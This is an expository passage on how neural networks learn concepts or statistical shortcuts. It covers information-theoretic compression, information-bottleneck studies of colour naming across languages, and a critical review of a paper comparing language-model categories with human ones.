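# Compression, prediction and abstraction in neural networks: when learned concepts are stable, and how to tell them from statistical shortcuts

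## What compression, prediction and abstraction mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the network predicts its data well. Some networks predict the next word of a text, and others predict the label that a person has given to a photograph. In both cases the data hold far more detail than the prediction needs. One hypothesis about where concepts come from is that a good concept conveys a lot and takes little information to encode, so a system under pressure to predict with few resources should learn concepts. The same pressure can also lead a network to learn a statistical shortcut, a cue that predicts well in the training data but fails elsewhere. The two main questions are therefore whether the concepts that networks learn are stable, and how to tell them from shortcuts.

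Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) illustrate this difficulty on a small scale with bird photographs in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of either water (an ocean or lake) or forest. The task is to separate water birds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from land birds (all the rest). In the training set, 95% of the water birds appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a water bird on land.

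A network can do well on these photographs by detecting either the shape of the bird or the water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a harsher variant of the dataset that leaves the mismatched photographs out of training, so that bird and background always agree and the training labels fit both rules equally well.

Suppose a network does learn to recognize the bird. Would a second network, trained from a different starting point, learn the same concept, and would the first network keep it across contexts? Given only a network with a high score, how can anyone tell which rule it follows?

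### Working definitions

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a new vector of numbers. The vector at a given layer is the input's *representation* at that layer. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) defines a representation more broadly, as any function of the input, possibly with some randomness. Vectors at a layer are a special case, so the mathematics below applies to them too.

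The *training distribution* is the range of cases from which the training data are drawn, together with how often each occurs. For the birds, it includes the species, the scenery and the 95-to-5 pairing of the two. A new photograph made the same way belongs to the training distribution even though the network has never processed it. Sagawa and colleagues made their test photographs differently, splitting each kind of bird equally between water and land. An *out-of-distribution test* uses cases whose statistics differ from those of the training data in a stated way.

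An *abstraction* is a representation or rule that treats different inputs alike because they share a property, and keeps doing so when surface features change. A network with an abstraction for water birds would group a puffin with a mallard, which do not look much alike, and would go on doing so in front of a bamboo forest. (Researchers disagree about what more an abstraction should have to satisfy, and the working definition leaves that open.)

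A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training distribution but not under the shifts one cares about. Calling a cue a shortcut therefore requires saying which shifts count. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, similarly define shortcuts as decision rules that pass tests from the training distribution but fail out-of-distribution ones, and they concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, for example, the water would be the right cue and the bird would be the shortcut.

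### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. For an outcome X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads one time in five has only 0.72 bits, because "tails" is a good guess in advance.

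Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is written as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight and reports only that the number is even. Three faces remain possible, so the uncertainty falls from log₂ 6 to log₂ 3, which is a reduction of 1 bit. The report "four or higher" also gives 1 bit about the face. But knowing whether the number is even gives only 0.08 bits about whether it is four or higher, so two summaries of the same thing can be equally informative and share very little information.

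The same arithmetic can measure how much information the background gives about the type of bird. If water birds and land birds were equally common (water birds are about a quarter of the real training set), the label would have an entropy of 1 bit. A background that matched the bird 95% of the time would supply 0.71 of that bit. It would supply nothing if each type of bird appeared equally often over water and land.

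### Why prediction is lossless compression

Compression is lossless if the receiver can recover the original exactly, and lossy if the receiver gets only an approximation. Lossless compression works by giving common patterns short descriptions and rare ones long descriptions. The best length for an outcome of probability p is −log₂ p bits. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token that the model predicts with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits. When the two appear in a row, their probabilities multiply to 1/32 and their lengths add up to 5 bits.

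Arithmetic coding turns these ideal lengths into an actual code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. "A" has probability 0.45 and gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The coder divides that stretch again for the second letter, and "I", with a probability of 0.6 after "A", gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the interval, and less probable letters narrow it more. At the end the coder sends a binary number that identifies the final interval, which takes more digits if the interval is narrow. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the letters. The whole message takes only a bit or two more than its ideal length.

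The sender and receiver must use exactly the same probabilities. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, point out that tiny rounding differences between two machines can corrupt one token and then everything after it. This is a practical problem for engineers sending compressed files, but it does not affect the equivalence between prediction and code length.

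Cross-entropy links compression and prediction to training. It is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, considers a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. A model that gives each digit a probability of 1/2 needs 10,000 bits to encode the sequence. A model that gives 0 a probability of 4/5 needs about 7,200, and if the digits really are independent, no model does better on average. In general, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and the excess above that minimum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch. Language models use cross-entropy as their training loss, so a lower loss means a shorter code for the text. Delétang and colleagues conclude that standard language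 model training already has maximum compression as its objective.

The length of the code depends on which regularities the model can use. Another of Grünwald's sequences consists of 2,500 repetitions of 0001. A model that uses only the frequency of 1s needs 0.81 bits per digit, whereas a model that also uses the preceding digits needs almost no bits once the pattern is under way. Fair coin tosses have no regularity for either model to use. A code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening such a sequence by more than 20 bits.

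A much shorter code is therefore strong evidence that the model has captured some regularity in the data, but not that the regularity will hold elsewhere. For example, a classifier might use only the background and give the matching label a probability of 0.95. In the simplified bird data, encoding a label then takes 0.07 bits when the background matches and 4.32 bits when it does not. The average is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit without the photograph, and it is just as low on new photographs from the training distribution. If half the backgrounds mismatch, the average rises to 2.2 bits, more than twice the length needed without the photograph.

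### Three things called compression

So far, compression has meant a short code for the data. Researchers use the same word for two other things.

One meaning of compression is a representation that deliberately discards information about the input. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give the example of a speech transcript, which has far lower entropy than the sound wave. It keeps all the words, but nobody can rebuild the voice from it. What can be safely discarded depends on the target, since identifying the speaker requires the voice. Their Information Bottleneck (IB) principle is to keep as little information about an input as possible for a given amount of information about a target. If the input is the roll of a fair die and the target is whether it is odd or even, a representation that copies the face holds 2.58 bits, of which 1 bit is about the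 target and 1.58 are superfluous. A representation that records only "odd" or "even" drops the superfluous bits and predicts the target equally well. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun describe this ideal case as the coarsest grouping of the inputs that loses nothing about the target.

The other is a short total description of model plus data. Grünwald notes that anyone who has already seen a sequence can devise a code that writes it as the single digit 1. The minimum description length principle (MDL) prevents this trick by also counting the bits needed to state the code. It chooses the model that minimizes the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to state the data given the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) applies this sum to classifiers, where the data to encode are the labels, and the sender and receiver both have the photographs.

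Whether a model compresses a file can depend on whether the model's own size is counted. Delétang and colleagues use a language model with 7 billion parameters to compress files of 1 gigabyte. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 14 gigabytes, so however well it compresses a file, the model and the compressed file together are far larger than the original. The model's size also depends on how it is encoded. Instead of sending the parameters, the sender can have the receiver repeat the training as the data arrive, and then only the training script counts toward the model's size.

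The three quantities can vary independently. The table compares four imaginary classifiers on the simplified bird data, assuming that classifying by the bird's body is always correct.

| Classifier | Code for the training labels | Information kept about the photograph | Length of the model | Result when backgrounds no longer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the background and keeps only its verdict | 0.29 bits per label | 1 bit | Short | Fails |
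| Reads the bird's body and keeps only its verdict | Near 0 | 1 bit | Longer | Works |
| Reads the bird's body but carries the whole photograph along | Near 0 | Everything | Longer | Works |
| Looks up each training photograph in a stored list | Near 0 | About 12 bits, enough to tell 4,795 photographs apart | Grows with every photograph | Has no answer for a new photograph |

Much of the disagreement about compression in neural networks comes from switching between these meanings. For example, the claim that training compresses is true almost by definition whenever the loss falls, if it refers to the code for the data. If it refers to representations, it is an empirical claim that we cannot check from the loss, because the two classifiers that use the bird's body have the same loss but keep very different amounts of information about the photograph. If it refers to the total description,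 whether it is true depends partly on how one measures the model's share of that description.

Delétang and colleagues also repeat a maxim from earlier work, that a model that compresses well generalizes well. The model's own length has to be counted, because otherwise the lookup list encodes its training labels in almost no bits. The background classifier's short code does generalize to new photographs from the training distribution, but not to photographs where the pairing of bird and scenery has changed.

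The variant without mismatched photographs is harder still, because the background supplies the full bit of information about the label. A classifier that uses the background and one that uses the bird therefore have equally short codes for the labels and can keep equally little information about the photograph. Only the length of the model can distinguish them, and the shorter model may well be the one that detects water.

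## Word meanings as a balance between simplicity and accuracy

The hypothesis that compression produces concepts has been tested most thoroughly on human vocabulary. English has one word for the hand and another for the arm, while some languages use a single word for both. Having two words lets a speaker be more exact but adds a distinction to learn and apply. Languages make this trade-off differently, yet unrelated languages often have very similar word meanings. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) argue that the Information Bottleneck (IB) principle explains both the differences and the similarities. On their account, every language's vocabulary conveys meaning nearly as accurately as its complexity allows, and languages differ mainly in how complex their vocabularies are.

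### The objective and a worked example

In this model, a speaker has a colour U in mind and says one word W, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word. The speaker's meaning M is a probability distribution over colours, because people cannot tell very similar shades apart with certainty. The speaker picks word w for meaning m with probability q(w|m), and these probabilities together make up the language's naming system. The listener knows this system and interprets a word as the average of the meanings it could express, weighted by their probabilities given the word.

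An efficient naming system minimizes

I(M;W) − β I(W;U).

The complexity of the system, I(M;W), is the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. Its accuracy, I(W;U), is the number of bits a word gives the listener about the colour. Raising the accuracy is equivalent to lowering the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the speaker meant and what the listener understood. One bit of accuracy offsets β bits of complexity.

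Suppose a world has four shades and four equally likely meanings. Each meaning assigns a probability of 0.75 to its own shade and 0.25 to that shade's neighbour. Shades 1 and 2 are neighbours, as are 3 and 4. Before hearing a word, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty because all four shades are equally likely.

Suppose one word covers meanings 1 and 2 and another covers 3 and 4. The word reveals which pair the speaker has in mind, so the complexity is 1 bit. A listener who hears the first word still has to choose between shades 1 and 2 at even odds, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the word has conveyed 1 bit. If one word instead covers meanings 1 and 3 and another covers 2 and 4, the complexity is still 1 bit, but a listener who hears the first word gives shades 1 and 3 a probability of 0.375 each and shades 2 and 4 a probability of 0.125 each. That leaves 1.81 bits of uncertainty,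 so the word has conveyed only 0.19 bits. A separate word for each meaning has a complexity of 2 bits and conveys 1.19 bits, which is all the information the meanings hold about the shades.

| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy | Value to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words: 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Two words: 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 1 | 0.19 | 1 − 0.19β |
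| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | 2 − 1.19β |

Two words for the neighbouring pairs are better than a single word when β exceeds 1. Four words are better than two only when β exceeds about 5.3, because telling neighbours apart takes one more bit and conveys only 0.19 bits more. The words that group 1 with 3 are never the best choice, because they use as many bits as the words for neighbours and convey less. In this sense, pressure to compress could produce sensible categories, because it favours grouping things that a listener can confuse without much harm.

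These figures assume that a speaker always uses the same word for the same meaning. If speakers may vary their choice, partial distinctions become worthwhile at a lower β. Once β passes 4, the best system begins to separate neighbouring meanings some of the time. At β = 5, speakers would use a meaning's own word about 88% of the time and its neighbour's word the other 12%. Categories with blurred edges can therefore be efficient, and don't necessarily show that speakers are careless.

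### Colour names in 111 languages

In the World Color Survey, native speakers of 110 languages of nonindustrialized societies named the same 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added American English. For each language, they took q(w|m) from the share of answers that gave each word for each chip.

The survey has no data on how similar the colours look or how often people need to talk about each one. To represent similarity, Zaslavsky and colleagues placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between nearby colours tracks how different they look. They represented each meaning as a bell-shaped distribution centred on its chip. They inferred need from the naming data by finding, for each language, how often each chip would have to come up for the language's words to be most informative. They then averaged these frequencies over languages. To limit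 overfitting, they scored each language with an estimate of need that excluded that language's data.

They then found the β at which each language comes closest to optimal and divided the remaining gap in the objective by β. This distance from the theoretical limit averaged 0.18 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The best-fitting β averaged 1.03 and varied by only about 0.01, but changes that small can take the ideal system from a handful of colour terms to a set close to that of English.

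The worked example suggests why a β so close to 1 supports several colour words. Separating the two pairs of neighbours is worthwhile as soon as β exceeds 1, because the pairs do not overlap and each extra bit of complexity in the word adds a full bit of accuracy. Broad colour categories are similar. As long as they are large compared with the blur around each colour, another distinction adds almost as much accuracy as complexity.

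Regier, Kemp and Kay had earlier proposed measuring complexity by the number of major colour terms. Zaslavsky and colleagues adapted this proposal to the same model and scored how far each language's naming differs from the ideal system under each objective. The score is 0 when a speaker of the real language and a speaker of the ideal one agree as well as two speakers of the same language would, and 1 when their words are unrelated. It averaged 0.18 for the IB and 0.47 for the objective that counts terms. But when they kept only the most common name for each chip, the two objectives did about equally well (0.31 and 0.32). The IB's advantage therefore comes from predicting where speakers of the same language disagree.

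Agarabi and Dyimini, for example, each have six major colour categories. Dyimini has a clear word for blue, while Agarabi speakers agree less about what to call the blue chips. The IB places both languages just past the value of β at which a blue category appears, with Dyimini slightly further along. More generally, the ideal systems gain new categories at particular values of β, just as the example did at 1 and 4, and naming is often inconsistent near those values. The categories appear in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 for the growth of colour vocabularies, which begins with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. The main mismatch is yellow, which emerges first in the ideal systems but is not dominant in the simplest languages in the survey, which have black, white and red.

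To test whether any reasonable-looking set of colour categories would come this close to the limit, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language's colour system. They shifted all the categories around the colour wheel, which keeps their sizes and arrangement but changes which hues they cover. In 93% of languages the real system was more efficient than all its variants, and in the rest it was more efficient than most. Efficiency therefore depends on the position of the categories as well as their general shape. The researchers attribute this to the irregular layout of the chips in CIELAB, where some hues reach much further from grey than others.

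### How languages could become efficient

Speakers don't calculate mutual information, so some other process must bring a naming system close to the limit. One candidate is iterated learning, in which one person learns a language from examples and then produces examples for the next person, and the language changes as it passes down the chain. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) used simulations and laboratory experiments to argue that linguistic structure arises because learning favours compressibility and communication favours expressivity. Carr et al. (2017) define expressivity as the number of meanings a language can express, and compressibility as the degree to which it reduces to basic units and rules for combining them.

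Three of the same researchers had already built a model that separates the two pressures (Smith, Tamariz and Kirby, 2013, *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*). Their simulations have only four meanings, each with two features, which can be pictured as red or blue squares and circles. There are also only four possible words, which makes 256 possible languages. The table gives one example of each important kind.

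| Language | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle | Bits conveyed about the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | aa | aa | aa | aa | 0 |
| Holistic | aa | ba | ab | bb | 2 |
| Compositional | aa | ab | ba | bb | 2 |

In the compositional language, the first letter stands for the colour and the second for the shape. The holistic language gives every object its own word without following this rule. Its letters do follow a pattern in the opposite order, but in the model only the first letter can express the first feature. The simulated learners start with a preference for languages with short descriptions, so they initially find the degenerate language the most plausible of the three and the holistic one the least.

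Each simulated pair learns from 20 examples and then communicates for 40 rounds. Twenty of the pair's own productions then become the next training examples. Smith and colleagues varied whether new learners replaced the pair after each round of training and communication, and whether speakers avoided ambiguous words:

- With new learners and no penalty for ambiguity, degenerate languages took over.
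- With the same pair throughout and a penalty for ambiguity, the holistic language with which the simulation began persisted.
- With new learners and a penalty for ambiguity, compositional languages took over.

Experiments with people show a similar pattern. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, taught participants random names for coloured moving shapes and passed each participant's answers to the next person in a chain. According to Smith and colleagues, the names became easier to learn because the language lost distinctions, and in the most extreme case a single name covered every object but one. In a second experiment, the researchers removed names that covered several objects before passing the examples on, and the names developed separate parts for colour, shape and motion. However, the evidence for this structure is weaker than its fame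 suggests. *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task* reanalysed the data and found that structure rose and then apparently fell, and it attributed the fall to chance in a dataset of only four chains.

Simplicity in these studies is different from low complexity in the IB. The holistic and compositional languages both have a complexity of 2 bits and equal accuracy, so they score the same on the IB objective. The compositional language is preferred because its rules take less space to state, which makes this a preference for short descriptions, as in minimum description length. This preference adds to the IB's explanation of which meanings share a word by explaining why the words themselves form a system.

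*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2024) combined the two lines of research. Its speakers and listeners are neural networks with a single hidden layer of 25 units. In each generation, a new speaker learns from 300 colour–name pairs produced by the previous speaker. The speaker and listener then play a game in which the speaker names a colour chip, the listener guesses which chip it was, and both receive a reward that grows with the similarity of the two colours. Finally, the speaker names colours for the next generation to learn from. The IB objective is not used in the training or the reward.

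The resulting systems had a median distance from the IB limit of 0.07 bits. Their complexity always fell within the range of the surveyed languages, 0.84 to 2.65 bits, even when the networks had 100 words available. With learning alone, the systems tended to be simpler than human ones, and about 6% ended up with a single category covering every colour. With communication alone, they tended to be more complex, and some went well beyond the range of the surveyed languages. Combining learning and communication also largely corrected the IB's worst prediction, which was for systems with three colour terms. Most of these runs ended with categories resembling those of real languages, and a smaller group ended with the ideal system, which no surveyed language has. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the human version is a near-optimal solution that cultural evolution reaches more easily than the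 optimal one.

It is less clear whether people also need communication to arrive at efficient systems. Xu and colleagues (2013) ran 20 chains of human learners, each starting from a random division of the colour chips into two to six categories. Over thirteen generations the systems became more regular and more like those of real languages, although the participants never had to communicate. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) reproduce the finding that these human chains end close to the IB limit, and run similar chains on language models. The human result fits an earlier argument by Carstensen and colleagues that learning itself favours informative categories. Carr and colleagues (2020) argue instead that learning contributes only simplicity. In simulations by Carlsson and colleagues, learning alone gave systems that were too simple but still quite accurate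 for their complexity, which partly supports both sides. The human participants also already knew colour words from their own language, which may explain some of the order they introduced.

### What the result depends on

The theoretical limit for colour depends on the assumed colour space and the assumed needs, and if either is wrong, a language may look efficient when it is not. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with different assumptions. In one version they replaced the CIELAB colour space with CIELUV, and in others they gave each colour a wider or narrower blur. They also tried treating every chip as equally common. Another version estimated need from how often colours appear on objects in photographs, assuming that people talk about objects more than backgrounds.

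| Assumption | Distance from the limit (bits) | Difference from the ideal system (0 to 1) | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| CIELUV colour space | 0.14 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| Narrower blur | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Much wider blur | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.77 |
| All colours equally common | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.06 |
| Need estimated from photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

The distance from the limit changes little, so the finding that languages are close to efficient does not depend on one choice. The finding that they resemble the ideal systems is less robust, since the difference between the two roughly doubles under either of the other estimates of need. The value of β depends strongly on the blur, so a β just above 1 is weak evidence that people everywhere value accuracy only slightly more than simplicity.

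The main estimate of need is also partly circular, because it comes from colour naming. Leaving out the language under test helps, but the remaining languages divide up colours in similar ways. The analysis that treats all colours as equally common avoids this problem, and in it the real languages do better than all their shifted variants in 98% of cases. But people surely do not talk about all colours equally often. The photographs may be no better as a guide, because they favour warm colours and give very little weight to black and white.

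Changes in need can change which categories are best even when perception stays the same. Suppose that meanings 1 and 2 in the worked example made up 98% of conversation. Two words for the neighbouring pairs would then convey only 0.14 bits, because the listener could nearly always guess the pair in advance. Two words that group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 would convey 0.19 bits, but at a much higher complexity. Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that differences in need shape colour naming. Zaslavsky and three co-authors replied in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) that perception matters as well.

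A system can also be near-optimal without efficiency having caused it. Carlsson and colleagues generated random systems by choosing a few chips as centres and assigning the other chips mainly to the closest centre. They kept only those within the human range of complexity, which had a median distance from the limit of 0.09 bits and were on the whole more efficient than the real languages. Yet 38% of them were clearly unlike any language in the survey. The comparison with chance depends heavily on how researchers generate the random systems. Zaslavsky and colleagues had also tried random systems, and theirs were less efficient than real languages, with an average distance of 0.33. They gave every category its own random stretch and direction, whereas Carlsson and colleagues made all the categories round.

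The random systems show that very different sets of categories can be almost equally efficient in the same colour space, with the same needs. Compression rules out many bad systems, including most of the shifted ones, but something else must determine which of the good ones a learner adopts. Compression alone therefore doesn't ensure that different learners arrive at the same concepts.

Iterated learning with communication could plausibly be that something else. When Carlsson and colleagues started their networks from 302 efficient but unfamiliar systems, the average difference from the most similar real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and the systems became slightly more efficient. They also tested an alternative explanation, that human categories are easy to learn because each forms a convex region of colour space, with no gaps or dents. Systems of vertical stripes, which divide the chips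 by hue alone, were as convex and as easy for networks to learn as the real ones. But they were not especially efficient, so convexity alone does not explain efficiency.

In simulations, researchers can also remove a pressure and watch the outcome change, which nobody can do with the history of a language. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found that networks playing a colour-discrimination game reached human-like levels of complexity and accuracy. This result depended on the networks using discrete signals, as words are. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient categories do not require any special feature of human biology. However, Carlsson and colleagues point out that the networks' categories differed somewhat from human ones, as one would expect if many efficient systems exist.

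Such simulations show that these pressures are enough to produce efficient naming in networks, but they are weaker evidence about how human languages became efficient. Carlsson and colleagues' networks receive colours as positions in CIELAB and encounter each colour at a frequency based on the survey's estimate of need. Some of the resemblance to human languages may come from those shared inputs. Carlsson and colleagues also leave open which details of their procedure are essential, and their agents communicate without the context that people use to work out what a speaker means.

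Colour may also be an unusually favourable case, because it has few dimensions and decades of research on perception have produced a standard map of it. Researchers have since extended the approach to less obviously perceptual vocabulary. Carlsson and colleagues list IB analyses that found efficiency in names for containers, in grammatical categories such as number and tense, and in systems of person (the distinctions behind "I", "you" and "they"). Other studies on their list reached similar conclusions about kinship terms, seasons, numerals and indefinite pronouns, using the broader idea that categories balance simplicity against informativeness. Imel and Zaslavsky count hundreds of languages across the domains studied with the IB.

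These extensions make it unlikely that efficient naming is peculiar to colour, although Zaslavsky took part in every IB analysis on that list. The meaning space is also harder to justify outside colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues describe it as the only part of their analysis that is specific to colour, and nobody has an equally well-tested space for tenses or pronouns. A researcher has to decide how much worse it is to mistake "we" for "they" than for "I", and the theoretical limit depends on that decision.

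## Whether language models divide up meaning as people do

Two papers from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, compare the categories of language models with those of people. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, conclude that human categories are inefficient and that language models compress meaning more tightly. Imel and Zaslavsky start from the evidence that human categories are close to the best possible compression, and ask whether language models can match them. Both papers build on the Information Bottleneck (IB) and cite the colour research. They disagree about human categories mainly because they measure efficiency differently, and the measure in *From Tokens to Thoughts* puts human categories at a disadvantage.

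### Birds, furniture and fruit

Shani and colleagues took their human data from three psychology studies of the 1970s, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Participants rated each item's *typicality*, or how well it fits its category. For example, a robin is a very typical bird, and an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash.

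The researchers compared these data with more than 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters. They needed the vectors inside the networks, so they could use only models with openly available parameters. For each item they collected two kinds of vector. A *static embedding* is the vector a network looks up for a token before processing any context. A *contextual embedding* is the word's vector at a later layer, in this case after the model has processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." If a model split a word into several tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' vectors.

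They then grouped the items with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into K clusters and adjusts the clusters until the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres stops shrinking. They set K to the number of human categories. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information (AMI), the mutual information between two groupings, rescaled so that 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

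In each model's best layer, AMI averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, so it uses the text on both sides of a word, whereas most current language models are decoders, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that store a single vector for each word, also came close to the best layers of modern models. Broad categories such as birds and furniture therefore seem to be easy to recover from the contexts in which words appear, even without a large model. Model size did matter when Shani and colleagues machine-translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They suspect that the smaller models had too little training text in those languages.

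The result for static embeddings is less secure. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 in the main text, but the values in their appendix table are much lower, between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and mostly below 0.1 for the decoders. The table also lists negative scores for normalized mutual information, which cannot be negative, so two of its columns may be swapped. The 0.55 figure for contextual embeddings doesn't depend on that table.

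Typicality was a harder test. Shani and colleagues measured how close in direction the vector for an item, such as "robin", was to the vector for its category, "bird". They then checked whether people rated the closer items as more typical. For most decoders the correlation was below 0.2. The table gives some results for the largest of the three human datasets, which has 552 items.

| Model | Correlation with typicality, static embeddings | Correlation with typicality, layer with the best AMI |
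|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Phi-2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | (has only one layer) |

Word2Vec has the highest correlation here, although it is by far the oldest method in the table. The CLIP encoder, which learned from captions paired with images, does nearly as well with its static embeddings.

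In BERT and CLIP, the layers that best separate categories are worse at preserving typicality. Shani and colleagues argue that this pattern is systematic, but it does not hold for models in general. Of the 30 models with both scores on this dataset, 15 had a lower typicality correlation in the layer with the best AMI, 13 had a higher one and two did not change.

It is also somewhat unclear what these correlations measure. In the main text, Shani and colleagues compare each item with the name of its category, but in an appendix caption they describe comparing it with the centre of the cluster. They also write in the caption that higher human scores mean *less* typical items, which would make a positive correlation a sign of disagreement. Presumably they reversed the scores first, since they treat positive correlations as agreement throughout. Either way, the correlations are small, so the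 finding that these vectors carry little information about typicality probably stands.

### The claim that models compress better than people

To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues score a grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group),

with β set to 1. A lower score counts as more efficient. The first term is the complexity of the grouping, or the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is. Since each item belongs to exactly one group, this depends only on the sizes of the groups. For example, 48 items in eight equal groups have a complexity of log₂ 48 − log₂ 6 = 3 bits. The second term, the spread, is meant to capture how much meaning the grouping loses. The clusters from the models had lower scores than the human categories at every number of clusters that Shani and colleagues tried.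 They infer that models favour statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning.

The problem is that the spread is measured in the model's own vector space, where k-means also looks for the clusters with the least spread. Suppose a model places four words along a line, with "robin" at 0, "chair" at 1, "emu" at 5 and "ottoman" at 6, perhaps because the first two words are common and the others rare. With two clusters, k-means would group "robin" with "chair" and "emu" with "ottoman", while people would put the two birds together and the two pieces of furniture together.

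| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin with emu, chair with ottoman | 1 bit | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| Robin with chair, emu with ottoman | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The second grouping scores much better, although it doesn't help anyone work out which of the four lays eggs. If the model had placed the two birds together and the two pieces of furniture together, k-means would have found the human categories, and both groupings would have had the same score. When the number and size of the groups are the same, human categories can at best tie with the optimal clusters. An AMI of 0.55 already shows that the human categories differ from the clusters, so a larger spread for the human categories is almost guaranteed and adds little evidence about people.

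The choice of items makes this worse. The psychologists wanted to study doubtful cases as well as clear ones, so their lists include a bat among the birds and a bandaid among the clothing. Including the bat makes the bird category more spread out in any sensible space.

Human categories could still have lower complexity than the clusters if their sizes were more uneven, but that seems unlikely. Shani and colleagues list scores for clusters from 13 models, ranging from 1.32 to 2.47. Ten categories of equal size would have a complexity of 3.32 bits before adding any spread. If the listed scores follow the formula, the clusters must have been few or very uneven in size, and either would lower their complexity.

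The score also doesn't compare the model with anything outside it, whereas the IB takes into account how much a listener learns about the world from a word. A model that gave every item the same vector would get a perfect score of 0, because a single cluster would have no complexity and no spread. A good score can therefore mean that a model has not learned to tell things apart. Something similar may explain the results for other languages. Shani and colleagues found more compression in the four translated versions than in English, and most of all in small models, which they attribute to a lack of training text.

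The scale of the vectors matters too. Doubling every coordinate makes the spread four times as large and leaves the complexity unchanged. Unless all models' vectors are first rescaled to the same overall size, β = 1 weights spread against complexity differently in each model. Shani and colleagues varied β and found that the balance between the two terms shifted less in encoders than in decoders. But changing β does not remove the advantage of k-means, which finds tight clusters however the spread is weighted.

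They also argue that compression does not predict how capable a model is, citing the correlation between L and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The main text gives this as "r = −0.20, ρ = 0.51", which looks like two correlations of opposite sign, but 0.51 is the p-value. The appendix gives the correlation as −0.202 with p = 0.508, and the 13 pairs of scores listed there do produce that correlation. With only 13 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.68 and 0.39. A correlation near −0.68 would mean that models with more efficient clusters do much better on MMLU, so the result is too weak to show that compression and MMLU scores are unrelated.

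A fairer comparison would score both groupings with a measure of similarity that comes from neither the model nor the categories, such as people's ratings of how similar pairs of items are. It could also compare the human categories with random groupings of the same sizes, as the colour researchers compared real naming systems with shifted ones. Shani and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their measures are a proxy and "one lens among many". They are less cautious in the rest of the paper, and end by suggesting that progress toward human-like AI may require preserving human inefficiencies.

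### How the categories develop during training

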